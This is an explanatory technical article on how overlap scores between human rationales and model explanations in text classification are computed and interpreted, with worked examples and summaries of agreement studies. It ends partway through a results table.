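# Disagreement Between Human Rationales and Model Explanations: What It Can Mean and How to Find the Cause

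## Human rationales, model explanations and how their overlap is scored

Text classifiers assign labels to texts, such as positive or negative for a film review, or supported or refuted for a factual claim. They learn from examples that people have labelled, and some of those people also mark the words that justify each label. These marked words are a *human rationale*. A *model explanation* is the set of words that an explanation method, or the model itself, reports as important to a prediction. Researchers often compare the two sets and express the match as one number, an *overlap score*. A low score may indicate a problem with the explanation or the model, depending on what each set of words records and how it was produced.

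### Where human rationales come from

The original purpose of collecting human rationales was to help classifiers learn from fewer labelled texts, not to evaluate explanations (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007, *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*). A label marks a review as positive but doesn't show which of its several hundred words made it so, and a learning program needs a lot of data to work that out. Highlighted phrases give the program a hint about which words matter. One of the three authors highlighted an average of 8.55 supporting phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. The guidelines instructed annotators to highlight words that would tell someone to see or avoid the film, but not to search for every one.

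For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained the classifier to classify the copy less confidently than the original. Their classifier gives every vocabulary word a weight and sums the weights, so a positive review *x* and its copy *v* must satisfy w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where w holds the word weights and μ is a fixed margin. With the largest training set, this method raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. For three of the four annotators in a timing study, labelling and highlighting together took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

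A side experiment in the same paper matters more for the comparison with model explanations. When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, an ordinary classifier did clearly worse, so the phrases carried much of the evidence. But a classifier that trained on the phrases alone did worse still. The text that nobody highlighted also held usable evidence about the verdict. (Part of that gap may only reflect how little text the phrases contain, and the classifier was a simple word-counting one.)

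The annotator of those 1,800 reviews marked support for a label that was already fixed, under guidelines that mentioned convincing someone else. The marks therefore justify the label, and may or may not resemble the thinking that leads a person to a verdict. Zaidan and colleagues expected annotators to run out of patience, be sloppy and favour some kinds of evidence over others. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later built a probabilistic model of how an annotator picks phrases.

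*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) established the standard way to judge explanations against human rationales. It is a benchmark, a shared collection of data and scoring rules, and it puts seven existing datasets into one format, each with labels and human rationales. The datasets are film reviews, encyclopedia passages with yes/no questions, factual claims to verify, reports of clinical trials, two question-answering sets, and e-SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither.

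DeYoung and colleagues distinguish *sufficient* rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from *comprehensive* ones, which contain all of it. The older datasets mostly contain sufficient rationales, so the team paid people to mark some texts exhaustively. The original rationales cover 7.45% of the text in the validation portion of the film reviews, while the exhaustive ones cover 19.1% of the text in the 50 reviews marked that way. A model explanation could therefore lose points for including words that would have earned points if annotators had been given the other instruction. Instructions can also make a match impossible. In e-SNLI pairs where the first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, so an explanation that highlights words in the first cannot match them there.

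Sen, Samory and colleagues point out in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that there is no standard wording for asking annotators for rationales. They also explain that using rationales as a reference assumes people mark all the patterns relevant to the task and only those. Two people with identical instructions often mark different words, so this assumption cannot hold exactly.

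### How a model explanation comes about

An *attribution method*, also called a saliency or salience method, scores each input word by its influence on a model's prediction. The main methods differ considerably in what they compute.

**Gradients.** A neural network reads each word as a long list of numbers. The gradient measures how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. This gives many values per word, which have to be combined into one. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared two common ways of doing this, the average and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For two of the three gradient methods tested, averaging gave some of the worst results in the study, probably because it smooths out the differences. But the L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot show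 whether a word counts for or against the label.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value. It comes from linear models, where coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the total. In a deep network, the product can badly misstate a feature's contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero, although only x could have raised the output.

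**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues repair this by starting from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, a list of zeros in place of each word) and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 along the other half. The attribution is the average gradient, ½, times the distance, 2, which equals 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline.

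*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. The coefficients are the word scores. Because the copies are random, the scores carry sampling uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

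**Shapley sampling.** Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a text of n words, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other words and f is the model's output when only those words are present. An illustrative case with two words: the output is 0.50 with neither word, 0.80 with "superb" alone, 0.60 with "but" alone and 0.95 with both. Adding "superb" raises it by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.35 if it comes second, so its score is 0.325. The score of "but" is the average of 0.10 and 0.15, or 0.125, and the two scores sum to the total rise of 0.45. Twenty words already have over a million subsets, so in practice one samples. One must also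 decide what "absent" means for a model that always expects a full text. A common answer is to fill the gap with values drawn from the training data.

**Attention weights.** Many networks, including the transformers behind current language models, compute weights that set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the computation. Anyone with access to the network can use these weights as scores. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) scored whole sentences this way and used the three with the largest weights to explain a film review's label. But the network has usually mixed information from the surrounding words into each position before it applies the weights, so a large weight at the position of "superb" may be partly due to "acting".

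**Self-explanations.** Language models can also produce explanations as text. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes methods that generate a readable justification alongside the prediction. A *self-explanation*, in the narrower sense that allows comparison with a human rationale, is a language model's answer when someone asks which input words its decision was based on. Getting this answer doesn't require gradients or thousands of reruns, so the method works even for models available only through a chat window. But the answer is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the computation that produced the label.

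Atanasova and colleagues found that these methods can give different and sometimes contradictory scores for the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is probably error, and some arises because the methods measure different kinds of influence. A gradient measures the effect of changing a word very slightly, while a Shapley value measures the effect of removing it.

### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

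All these methods are meant to identify the model's *reliance*, which is the set of words its prediction actually depends on. Experimenters can't observe reliance directly, so they have to infer it, for example by removing words and seeing how the prediction changes.

An explanation can therefore be good in two separate senses. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it shows what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the program, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are also easy to build, because a separate text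 generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sentences that people like, whatever the classifier is doing.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. That seems right in ordinary cases, but the argument doesn't apply when an experimenter builds a model to rely on known features. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will misrepresent the model on some inputs, and finding out how often and where this happens is more useful than looking for a single counterexample.

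Overlap with a human rationale measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues say explicitly that such agreement does not establish whether the model relied on those words. Overlap is also an indirect measure of plausibility, since people may find an explanation convincing even if they would not have written it. Strout and colleagues make this point, so they showed crowd workers two copies of a review with different sentences highlighted and asked which copy better supported the label. Overlap scores are much cheaper than collecting such judgments, because one set of human rationales can be used for every model and explanation method.

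### Scoring the overlap

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. A person marks "acting" and "superb". An attribution method ranks "but" first, "superb" second, "plot" third and "acting" fourth, with the other five words below.

Most scores compare two sets of words, so they require a cutoff in the ranking. If the cutoff is three words, the explanation is "but", "superb" and "plot", and it shares one word, "superb", with the rationale.

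*Precision* is the share of the explanation's words that the person also marked: 1/3. *Recall* is the share of the person's words that the explanation contains: 1/2. *Token F1* combines them as a harmonic mean (a token is a word or piece of a word, here simply a word):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1/3) × (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40

*Intersection-over-union*, or IoU, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set. The two sets together hold four words ("but", "superb", "plot", "acting"):

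IoU = 1/4 = 0.25

Both scores move with the cut, although nothing about the model, the method or the person has changed:

| Words selected | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0 | 0 |
| but, superb | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| but, superb, plot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| but, superb, plot, acting | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With two words instead of three, F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and IoU from 0.25 to 0.33. On a single text, the two scores always rank explanations in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so reporting both adds little.

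*Average precision* avoids the cut. One goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each word that the person marked, and takes the mean. "Superb" is in second place, where one of two words so far is a match; "acting" is in fourth place, where two of four are:

AP = (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50

Atanasova and colleagues average this figure over a dataset. ERASER uses a similar measure, the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the cutoff moves down the ranking.

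These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. Shuffling the example's nine words at random gives an average precision of 0.40 on average, so the method's 0.50 is only a little better than chance. Three words picked at random give an average F1 of about 0.27. The chance level also varies widely between datasets. In ERASER, random word scores give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.594 on a commonsense question set, where texts average 28 tokens and people marked about a quarter of them. On the clinical-trial reports, which average 4,761 tokens with little more than 1% marked, the area is 0.014.

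Some published scores resemble the ones above but are computed differently. ERASER's "IOU F1" compares whole phrases. It counts a predicted phrase as a match if its IoU with a marked phrase exceeds 0.5, then computes F1 over these matches. With the person's original marks, the three-word explanation still scores 0.40. If the person had marked "the acting is superb" as one phrase, "superb" would cover only a quarter of it, and the score would drop to zero. Token F1 would fall only to 0.29.

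All of these scores also weight every marked word equally. In Sen and colleagues' example, "He's not too bad", a person marks "not", "too" and "bad". An explanation consisting of "not" and "bad" gets the same overlap score as one consisting of "too" and "bad", even though the second omits the negation, which is the reason for the label. Scoring also requires choosing which label to explain. Atanasova and colleagues always compute word scores for the correct label, so when the model is wrong, the overlap is scored on an explanation for a label it did not predict.

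A low score sometimes has a clear cause. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which no person would mark as a reason for either label. Word counts from the training data were needed to show that the classifier was at fault, rather than LIME. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they found it hard to tell a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method with any empirical test of attribution methods they could think of.

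There are no such word counts for the film-review sentence, and "but" is less obviously irrelevant than "Posting". It carries no praise, so the person had no reason to mark it, yet it does signal that the acting outweighs the plot. What can we conclude about the method, the classifier or the person's marks from a token F1 of 0.40 alone?

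## The theoretical argument: why one overlap score cannot identify the cause

We can conclude almost nothing about the cause of a disagreement from a token F1 of 0.40 alone. Let H be the words in the human rationale, M the words the model relied on, and E the words in the explanation. An overlap score compares only H with E. To tell whether the disagreement comes from the explanation method, the model or the person's marks, we would also need to know M, which nobody can observe directly.

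### What can produce a low score

If the model relied on exactly the words the person marked (M = H), a low score means that E doesn't match M, which is *method error*. If E matches M, a low score means that M differs from H. The model may then rely on words that don't support the label (*model fault*), or on words that do support it but that the person didn't mark (*different valid reasoning*).

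Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, repeat a warning by Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from an error in the model or an error in the explanation method. They add that inspecting the explanation cannot settle which. About a third of the 300-odd papers in their review relied on such inspection alone. The warning omits a third possibility, that the model reasons validly but differently from people. Sen and colleagues note that people also use language systems to discover patterns nobody had noticed, and there an explanation need not match anyone's intuition.

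Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar measure for images, the share of the attribution that falls inside a box a person drew around the object. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which the box measure counts as an error. An insect's surroundings are real evidence about its species, but they could also mislead the network about a different insect on the same leaf. The score is the same whether relying on the leaf is reasonable or a flaw.

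### Three stories about "but"

In the film-review sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", H consists of "acting" and "superb", and E consists of "but", "superb" and "plot". At least three hypothetical causes could explain why "but" is in E.

Perhaps the method misreports. The model relied on "acting" and "superb", but the method scores each word by deleting it, and without "but" the sentence reads "The plot is thin the acting is superb". The model has rarely met broken sentences like this, so its output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same worry about images with altered pixels. (One could reply that the model does then depend on "but". It depends on having an intact sentence, which is different from treating the word as evidence of praise.)

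Perhaps the model learned to associate both "but" and "plot" with praise, the former because reviewers who liked a film often concede a weakness first. This would be a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data and fails when the data change. It would also push the prediction for "The acting is superb but the plot is thin" towards positive.

The model may instead use "but" to give the second clause more weight, so "superb" outweighs the complaint about the plot. This is a sensible way to read the sentence. If so, swapping the clauses would make the model's prediction less positive.

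| What happened (illustrative) | M | E | Token F1 of E against H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method misreports | acting, superb | but, superb, plot | 0.40 |
| The model treats "but" as praise | but, superb, plot | but, superb, plot | 0.40 |
| The model uses "but" to weight the second clause | but, superb, plot | but, superb, plot | 0.40 |
| The model treats "but" as praise and the method misreports | but, superb, plot | acting, superb | 1.00 |

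The two middle rows have the same M, so even a perfect explanation method, one that always returned E = M, could not distinguish the shortcut from the sensible reading. They differ in how the model uses the words, and that difference only shows up on other inputs. A list of words is also a poor description of the sensible reading. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations made of word scores rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. In the sensible reading, "but" contributes nothing by itself and only changes how much the other words count.

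The person's marks can also be at fault. "Acting" and "superb" both appear in the reversed sentence, which is arguably a negative verdict, so a careful reader must have used more than those two words. The reader surely noticed "but" and didn't think to mark it. An incomplete H like this lowers the score of an accurate explanation of a sound model. Studies show that annotators leave things out in many ways. The score also depends on the scoring rule. The same ranking of words gave an F1 anywhere from 0 to 0.67, depending on the cutoff.

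H can also suit one model better than another. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) measured, on six datasets, whether human rationales were enough for a model to make its prediction and whether removing them changed that prediction. The results varied greatly across models and classes. So the distance between H and M depends on the model as well as the annotations, and a drop in overlap after switching models doesn't show that the explanation method handles the new model badly.

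### Method error needs a definite question

Two explanation methods can list different words for the same prediction without either being wrong, but such conflicts are still a practical problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets, and surveyed data scientists about how they resolve the conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

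Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from a baseline of x₁ = x₂ = 0 to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path between the two points. A Shapley calculation gives each input ½, because neither can raise the output while the other is still at 0. Although the function is fully known, they call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that attribution methods fail when someone uses them to answer a question they were not designed for, such as by reading a causal claim into scores that don't support one.

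*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which weight times pixel value is an exact explanation. The pixel with the largest explanation score always fell inside a box around the digit, a hit rate of 100%. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top-left corner had the largest explanation score for every digit. This raised all the class scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the hit rate fell to 0%.

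Wang and Wang conclude that people should attribute a mismatch with prior knowledge to the model, not the explanation. That follows in their example because the explanation is exact by construction. Explanations of deep networks have no such guarantee, so the mismatch could also come from the explanation method. Even in their example, the corner pixel affects every digit's score but never affects which digit scores highest, so whether it belongs in M depends on whether one wants to explain the scores or the predicted digit.

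### High overlap is ambiguous too

In the last row of the table, two errors cancel and the score is perfect. Wang and Wang include this possibility in their list of combinations. When the model works as people expect, a faithful explanation scores high and an unfaithful one scores low. When the model works in some other way, a faithful explanation scores low, and they list the score of an unfaithful one as "uncertain".

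Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how such a cancellation could arise in a system built to be transparent. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone, so many researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation. Suppose a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose also that "Iran" correlates strongly with negative reviews in the training data, and that the developers trained the selector to imitate human rationales. The selector can in effect classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", the word a person would choose to justify a negative verdict. The highlight would look like a human rationale, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the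 prediction.

The example is fictional, but the same paper reports a related experiment on three real systems of this type. A separate network predicted each system's decision from only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. This shows that highlights can carry information about the decision that a reader would not look for, though it doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

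An explanation can also match human rationales without depending on the model. Nauta and colleagues cite the finding that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes in any picture without using the classifier. People see the outlined object and mistake the outline for the classifier's reason.

Self-explanations from language models seem especially vulnerable to this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on people's ratings of answers may work against faithful self-explanations, and that most evaluations of them measure only plausibility. In the general structure that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes, one process produces the answer and another produces the explanation, and the second must model the first for its explanations to be consistently faithful. A text generator that only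 imitates human explanations can match human rationales without modeling the process that produced the answer.

### How far a low score should move anyone

Bayes' rule shows how much a score can say about its cause. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that exactly one of three causes is at work (method error, model fault or different valid reasoning) and that each has a prior probability of one third. Suppose low overlap occurs with probability 0.7 under method error and 0.6 under each of the other two. The overall probability of a low score is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.63, so

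P(method error | low overlap) = (1/3 × 0.7) / 0.63 ≈ 0.37

and the other two come out at about 0.32 each. Before the score, all three stood at 0.33. A high score would have moved them about as little, to 0.27, 0.36 and 0.36.

Low overlap is common under every cause. How much a result shifts belief toward one cause over another depends on how much more often that cause produces it, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 are too close to shift belief much. By contrast, a single test result that occurred nine times in ten under method error and one time in ten otherwise would raise the probability of method error to 0.82. The causes also combine in practice, which spreads belief over more possibilities.

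If one cause were responsible for every text, scoring more texts could help identify method error, which would produce low scores on 70% of a large dataset rather than 60%. But we would need to know these rates in advance, from experiments where the cause is already known. More texts would still not distinguish model fault from different valid reasoning, because under these assumptions both produce low scores equally often.

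In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) applies similar reasoning to the claim that language models explain human choices. Wang recommends asking whether a weaker system that predicts or narrates choices without tracking their source could pass the same evaluation. When the evaluation is an overlap score, an edge detector or a system that imitates annotators could pass.

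### The case for keeping people out of it

Jacovi and Goldberg object to data that people supply for the same reason they object to human judges of faithfulness. They argue that nobody can provide correct answers about M for a method to learn from or for an evaluator to score against.

They also object to using *gold labels*, the correct answers that people assign to the texts. An explanation method should work as well on wrong predictions as on right ones, and an evaluation that uses gold labels adds assumptions about what the model should do. Suppose the classifier had called the film sentence negative because of "thin". A faithful explanation of that mistake would highlight "thin" and share no words with H, which justifies the positive label. A method that always highlighted "superb" would score better, so overlap penalises faithful methods on wrong predictions, which are the ones developers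 most need to understand.

Finally, they criticize judging explanations by how well people perform with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones and do better at their task, even though every explanation misrepresents how the model works. Overlap scores would also be misleading here. Random content words will match a human rationale more often than random punctuation marks will, so researchers would find higher overlap on correct predictions and might conclude that the explanations reflect how the model works.

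Without human rationales, an evaluator has to rely on indirect tests of the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will say to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve those predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cautions that all such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions. Sun also found that faithfulness and human agreement can diverge in practice. Explanations made of linked phrases did best on most criteria, but with a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and how much the prediction depended on the highlighted text.

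### Do the same predictions imply the same reasoning?

Jacovi and Goldberg also set out the assumptions behind existing faithfulness tests. One, which they call the *model assumption*, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. They present this as a working assumption of the field and leave its merits for others to discuss.

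The model assumption can fail because different valid reasoning can lead to the same label. One classifier may label the film sentence positive because of "superb", and another because it gives more weight to the clause after "but". A faithful method should report this difference, but under the model assumption, that report would count against the method.

The assumption is easier to defend if "the same predictions" means the same outputs on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for two networks that are equivalent in this sense, even if they work differently inside. That is reasonable for word scores, since deleting or swapping words produces another input on which the two networks agree. The classifier with the "but" shortcut and the one that weights clauses are not equivalent in this sense, because they give different outputs for the reversed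 sentence. But a test set covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites work by Brunet, Anderson and Zemel in which models of similar accuracy had very different explanations after changes to the random seed and training settings.

When a model and a person choose the same label, that is weak evidence that they reasoned the same way. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, note that with two labels, even completely random reasoning gives the same prediction half the time. They also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, with 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, and on 68.4% of those it had answered correctly. In most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1.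 A person would mark words in the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model would often give them little weight.

### What overlap can test

Ju and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with human marks cannot refute an attribution method, but they don't dismiss the comparison entirely. Gradient and deletion methods don't use human annotations, so if their output resembles what people mark, the resemblance plausibly comes from the model. This is a fair point, but the edge detector is the main exception, since its resemblance to human marks comes from the picture.

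The best defence of overlap is that the score is a reasonable test of one component once the others have been checked with independent evidence. If an experimenter knows that M = H and that the marks are complete, low overlap shows an error in the explanation method. If other tests have shown that E is close to M, low overlap shows a difference between the model and the person.

For IoU this can be made exact, because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality:

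d(H, M) ≥ d(H, E) − d(E, M), where d = 1 − IoU

In the film example, d(H, E) = 0.75. With no information about the explanation method, d(E, M) could also be 0.75, and the model may have relied on exactly the person's words. Suppose independent tests showed that d(E, M) is at most 0.25. Then d(H, M) is at least 0.5, so the model did not rely on exactly the words "acting" and "superb". Tests on changed inputs would still be needed to find out whether any other words it used support the label.

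The order of the checks therefore matters. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, recommends checking first that explanations are consistent, then that they agree with expert annotations, and only then that they reflect the model's reasoning. This order saves time for the medical experts who judge usefulness at the end. But a faithful explanation of a faulty model would fail the agreement check, and evaluators would discard it before checking whether it was faithful.

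## Agreement studies: overlap measured on ordinary trained models

Most published overlap scores come from ordinary classifiers, and nobody knows which parts of the input these classifiers rely on. In the main early study of such classifiers, Atanasova and colleagues varied the task, the model and the explanation method separately.

Their tasks were e-SNLI, film reviews, and a set of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. For each task they trained a CNN, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words; an LSTM, which processes text word by word, keeping a running summary; and BERT, the only transformer of the three. They trained every model five times from different random seeds (starting values) and kept untrained copies with random weights. They generated explanations with three gradient methods, Shapley sampling, LIME, and *occlusion*, which blanks out one word at a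 time and measures the change in the output.

### One model, many overlap scores

These are some of their average precision scores on e-SNLI, with each model's classification F1 (how well it predicts the labels) in the last row:

| | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.511 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.502 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.487 | 0.358 |
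| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.356 | 0.435 | 0.364 |
| Random word scores | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Classification F1 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.793 |

For BERT, overlap ranges from 0.356 to 0.624 depending on the explanation method. The highest and lowest scores use the same gradients from the same trained networks and differ only in how they combine the many values for each word into one, so BERT's reliance on each word is identical in both cases. Someone who had computed only the lowest score, which averages the values, might have concluded that BERT barely agrees with people.

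With the method fixed, overlap also changes with the model. Occlusion gives 0.537 for BERT and 0.358 for the LSTM. The random seed matters much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.014 for any score in the table. (This is the spread of the dataset average. Two seeds can have the same average and still produce different explanations for a particular text.)

BERT has the highest overlap score in the table and also on the film reviews. On the tweets, however, the CNN's best method reached 0.816 and BERT's reached 0.774. The LSTM classifies e-SNLI slightly better than the CNN, but its overlap with human rationales is lower for every method in the table. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's internal representations may align less with human rationales. The scores are also consistent with the explanation methods being less accurate on the LSTM.

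Scores from different tasks are even harder to compare. BERT's best score on the film reviews is only 0.193, but people marked about 56 of 835 words per review, so scoring words at random gets 0.079. Relative to chance, BERT's best score is slightly higher on the film reviews than on e-SNLI (2.4 times against 2.1). BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so its input probably left out the end of many reviews, and it could not have relied on anything people marked there.

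The untrained models give a stricter baseline than random scores. For BERT, the plain gradient with the L2 norm scores 0.615 after training and 0.255 before, so nearly all of the agreement comes from what BERT learned. The LSTM scores 0.502 after training and 0.410 before, so training adds only 0.09, and the untrained LSTM is already well above the chance level of 0.297. One possible reason is position, since an untrained network may be more sensitive to some parts of the input, and the e-SNLI instructions led annotators to mark many words in the second sentence.

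Averaged gradient × input scores are very close to the untrained baseline. On the LSTM, they are 0.364 with training and 0.349 without. Scores for averaged guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that passes only non-negative values back through the network, are also very close to the baseline. On BERT, however, the averaged plain gradient scores 0.614, almost the same as with the L2 norm, so averaging is not always harmful.

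How much attribution methods disagree with each other also depends on the model. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) had a τ of 0.87 for an LSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Kendall's τ somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because it also counts the order of words that hardly matter. For example, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" in one sentence where the average τ was 0.01.

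Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the use case. This is a reasonable way to find an explanation that users will accept, but a risky way to find out what the model relied on. Choosing the method that best matches people tends to produce a fairly high overlap even if the model relied on different evidence than people do.

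### High overlap and high faithfulness do not always go together

Atanasova and colleagues also ran a masking test. They hid the top-scoring 10% of words, then 20%, and so on, and computed the area under the model's performance curve. A small area means that performance fell quickly, as it should if the model's predictions depended on the top-scoring words.

Gradient methods with the L2 norm did well on both measures, but other methods did not. On e-SNLI with BERT, occlusion had an overlap of 0.537, far above chance, while its masking result was 55.24, close to the 56.05 for randomly ordered words. The CNN trained on tweets gives a sharper example:

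| Method | Overlap (chance 0.573) | Masking area (random 56.45, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.789 | 64.72 |
| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.501 | 44.93 |

Shapley sampling agrees with people far more than guided backpropagation, whose agreement is below chance. But hiding Shapley sampling's top words hurts the CNN less than hiding words in random order, and guided backpropagation's top words matter more to the CNN. Choosing between the two by overlap would therefore favor the method that was worse at finding words the CNN relied on. Masking has its own problems, such as producing broken sentences, so this result doesn't prove that the Shapley scores are wrong. It does show that overlap cannot replace a test of faithfulness, and Atanasova and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

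### Explaining the correct label

Atanasova and colleagues always explain the correct label. Judging by classification F1, the model predicted a different label for between a tenth and a quarter of the e-SNLI explanations. The choice is reasonable in that the human rationale also justifies the correct label, but it can hide which words led to the model's mistakes.

Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" negative because of "thin". Occlusion for the positive label gives "superb" and "acting" high scores, because blanking out either word lowers the positive output. Blanking out "thin" raises that output, so "thin" gets a negative score and ranks last. If a person marked "acting" and "superb", average precision is 1.0, which indicates full agreement even though the model's error was caused by a word the person didn't mark.

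A gradient method with the L2 norm has no negative scores, so "thin" would stay near the top and the overlap would be lower. The same mistake can therefore lower the overlap for one method but not for another. To avoid this, researchers would have to explain the predicted label and report correct and incorrect predictions separately.

### Language models that pick their own words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, extended the comparison to language models that can generate explanations of their own answers. The study has since been updated with newer models and now covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Without training on the tasks, the models classified each text from a prompt and then listed the words that supported the answer.

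Brandl and Eberle measured overlap with *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of words on which the two sets agree (both include the word or both leave it out), and p_e is the share expected if each set kept its size but its words were chosen at random. In the earlier film example, the person marked "acting" and "superb", and the explanation listed "but", "superb" and "plot". They agree on six of nine words, so p_o = 0.67. With p_e = 0.59, kappa is 0.18, well below the token F1 of 0.40.

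The four models' self-explanations reached these levels of agreement with human rationales:

| Task | Average length (tokens) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, English | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
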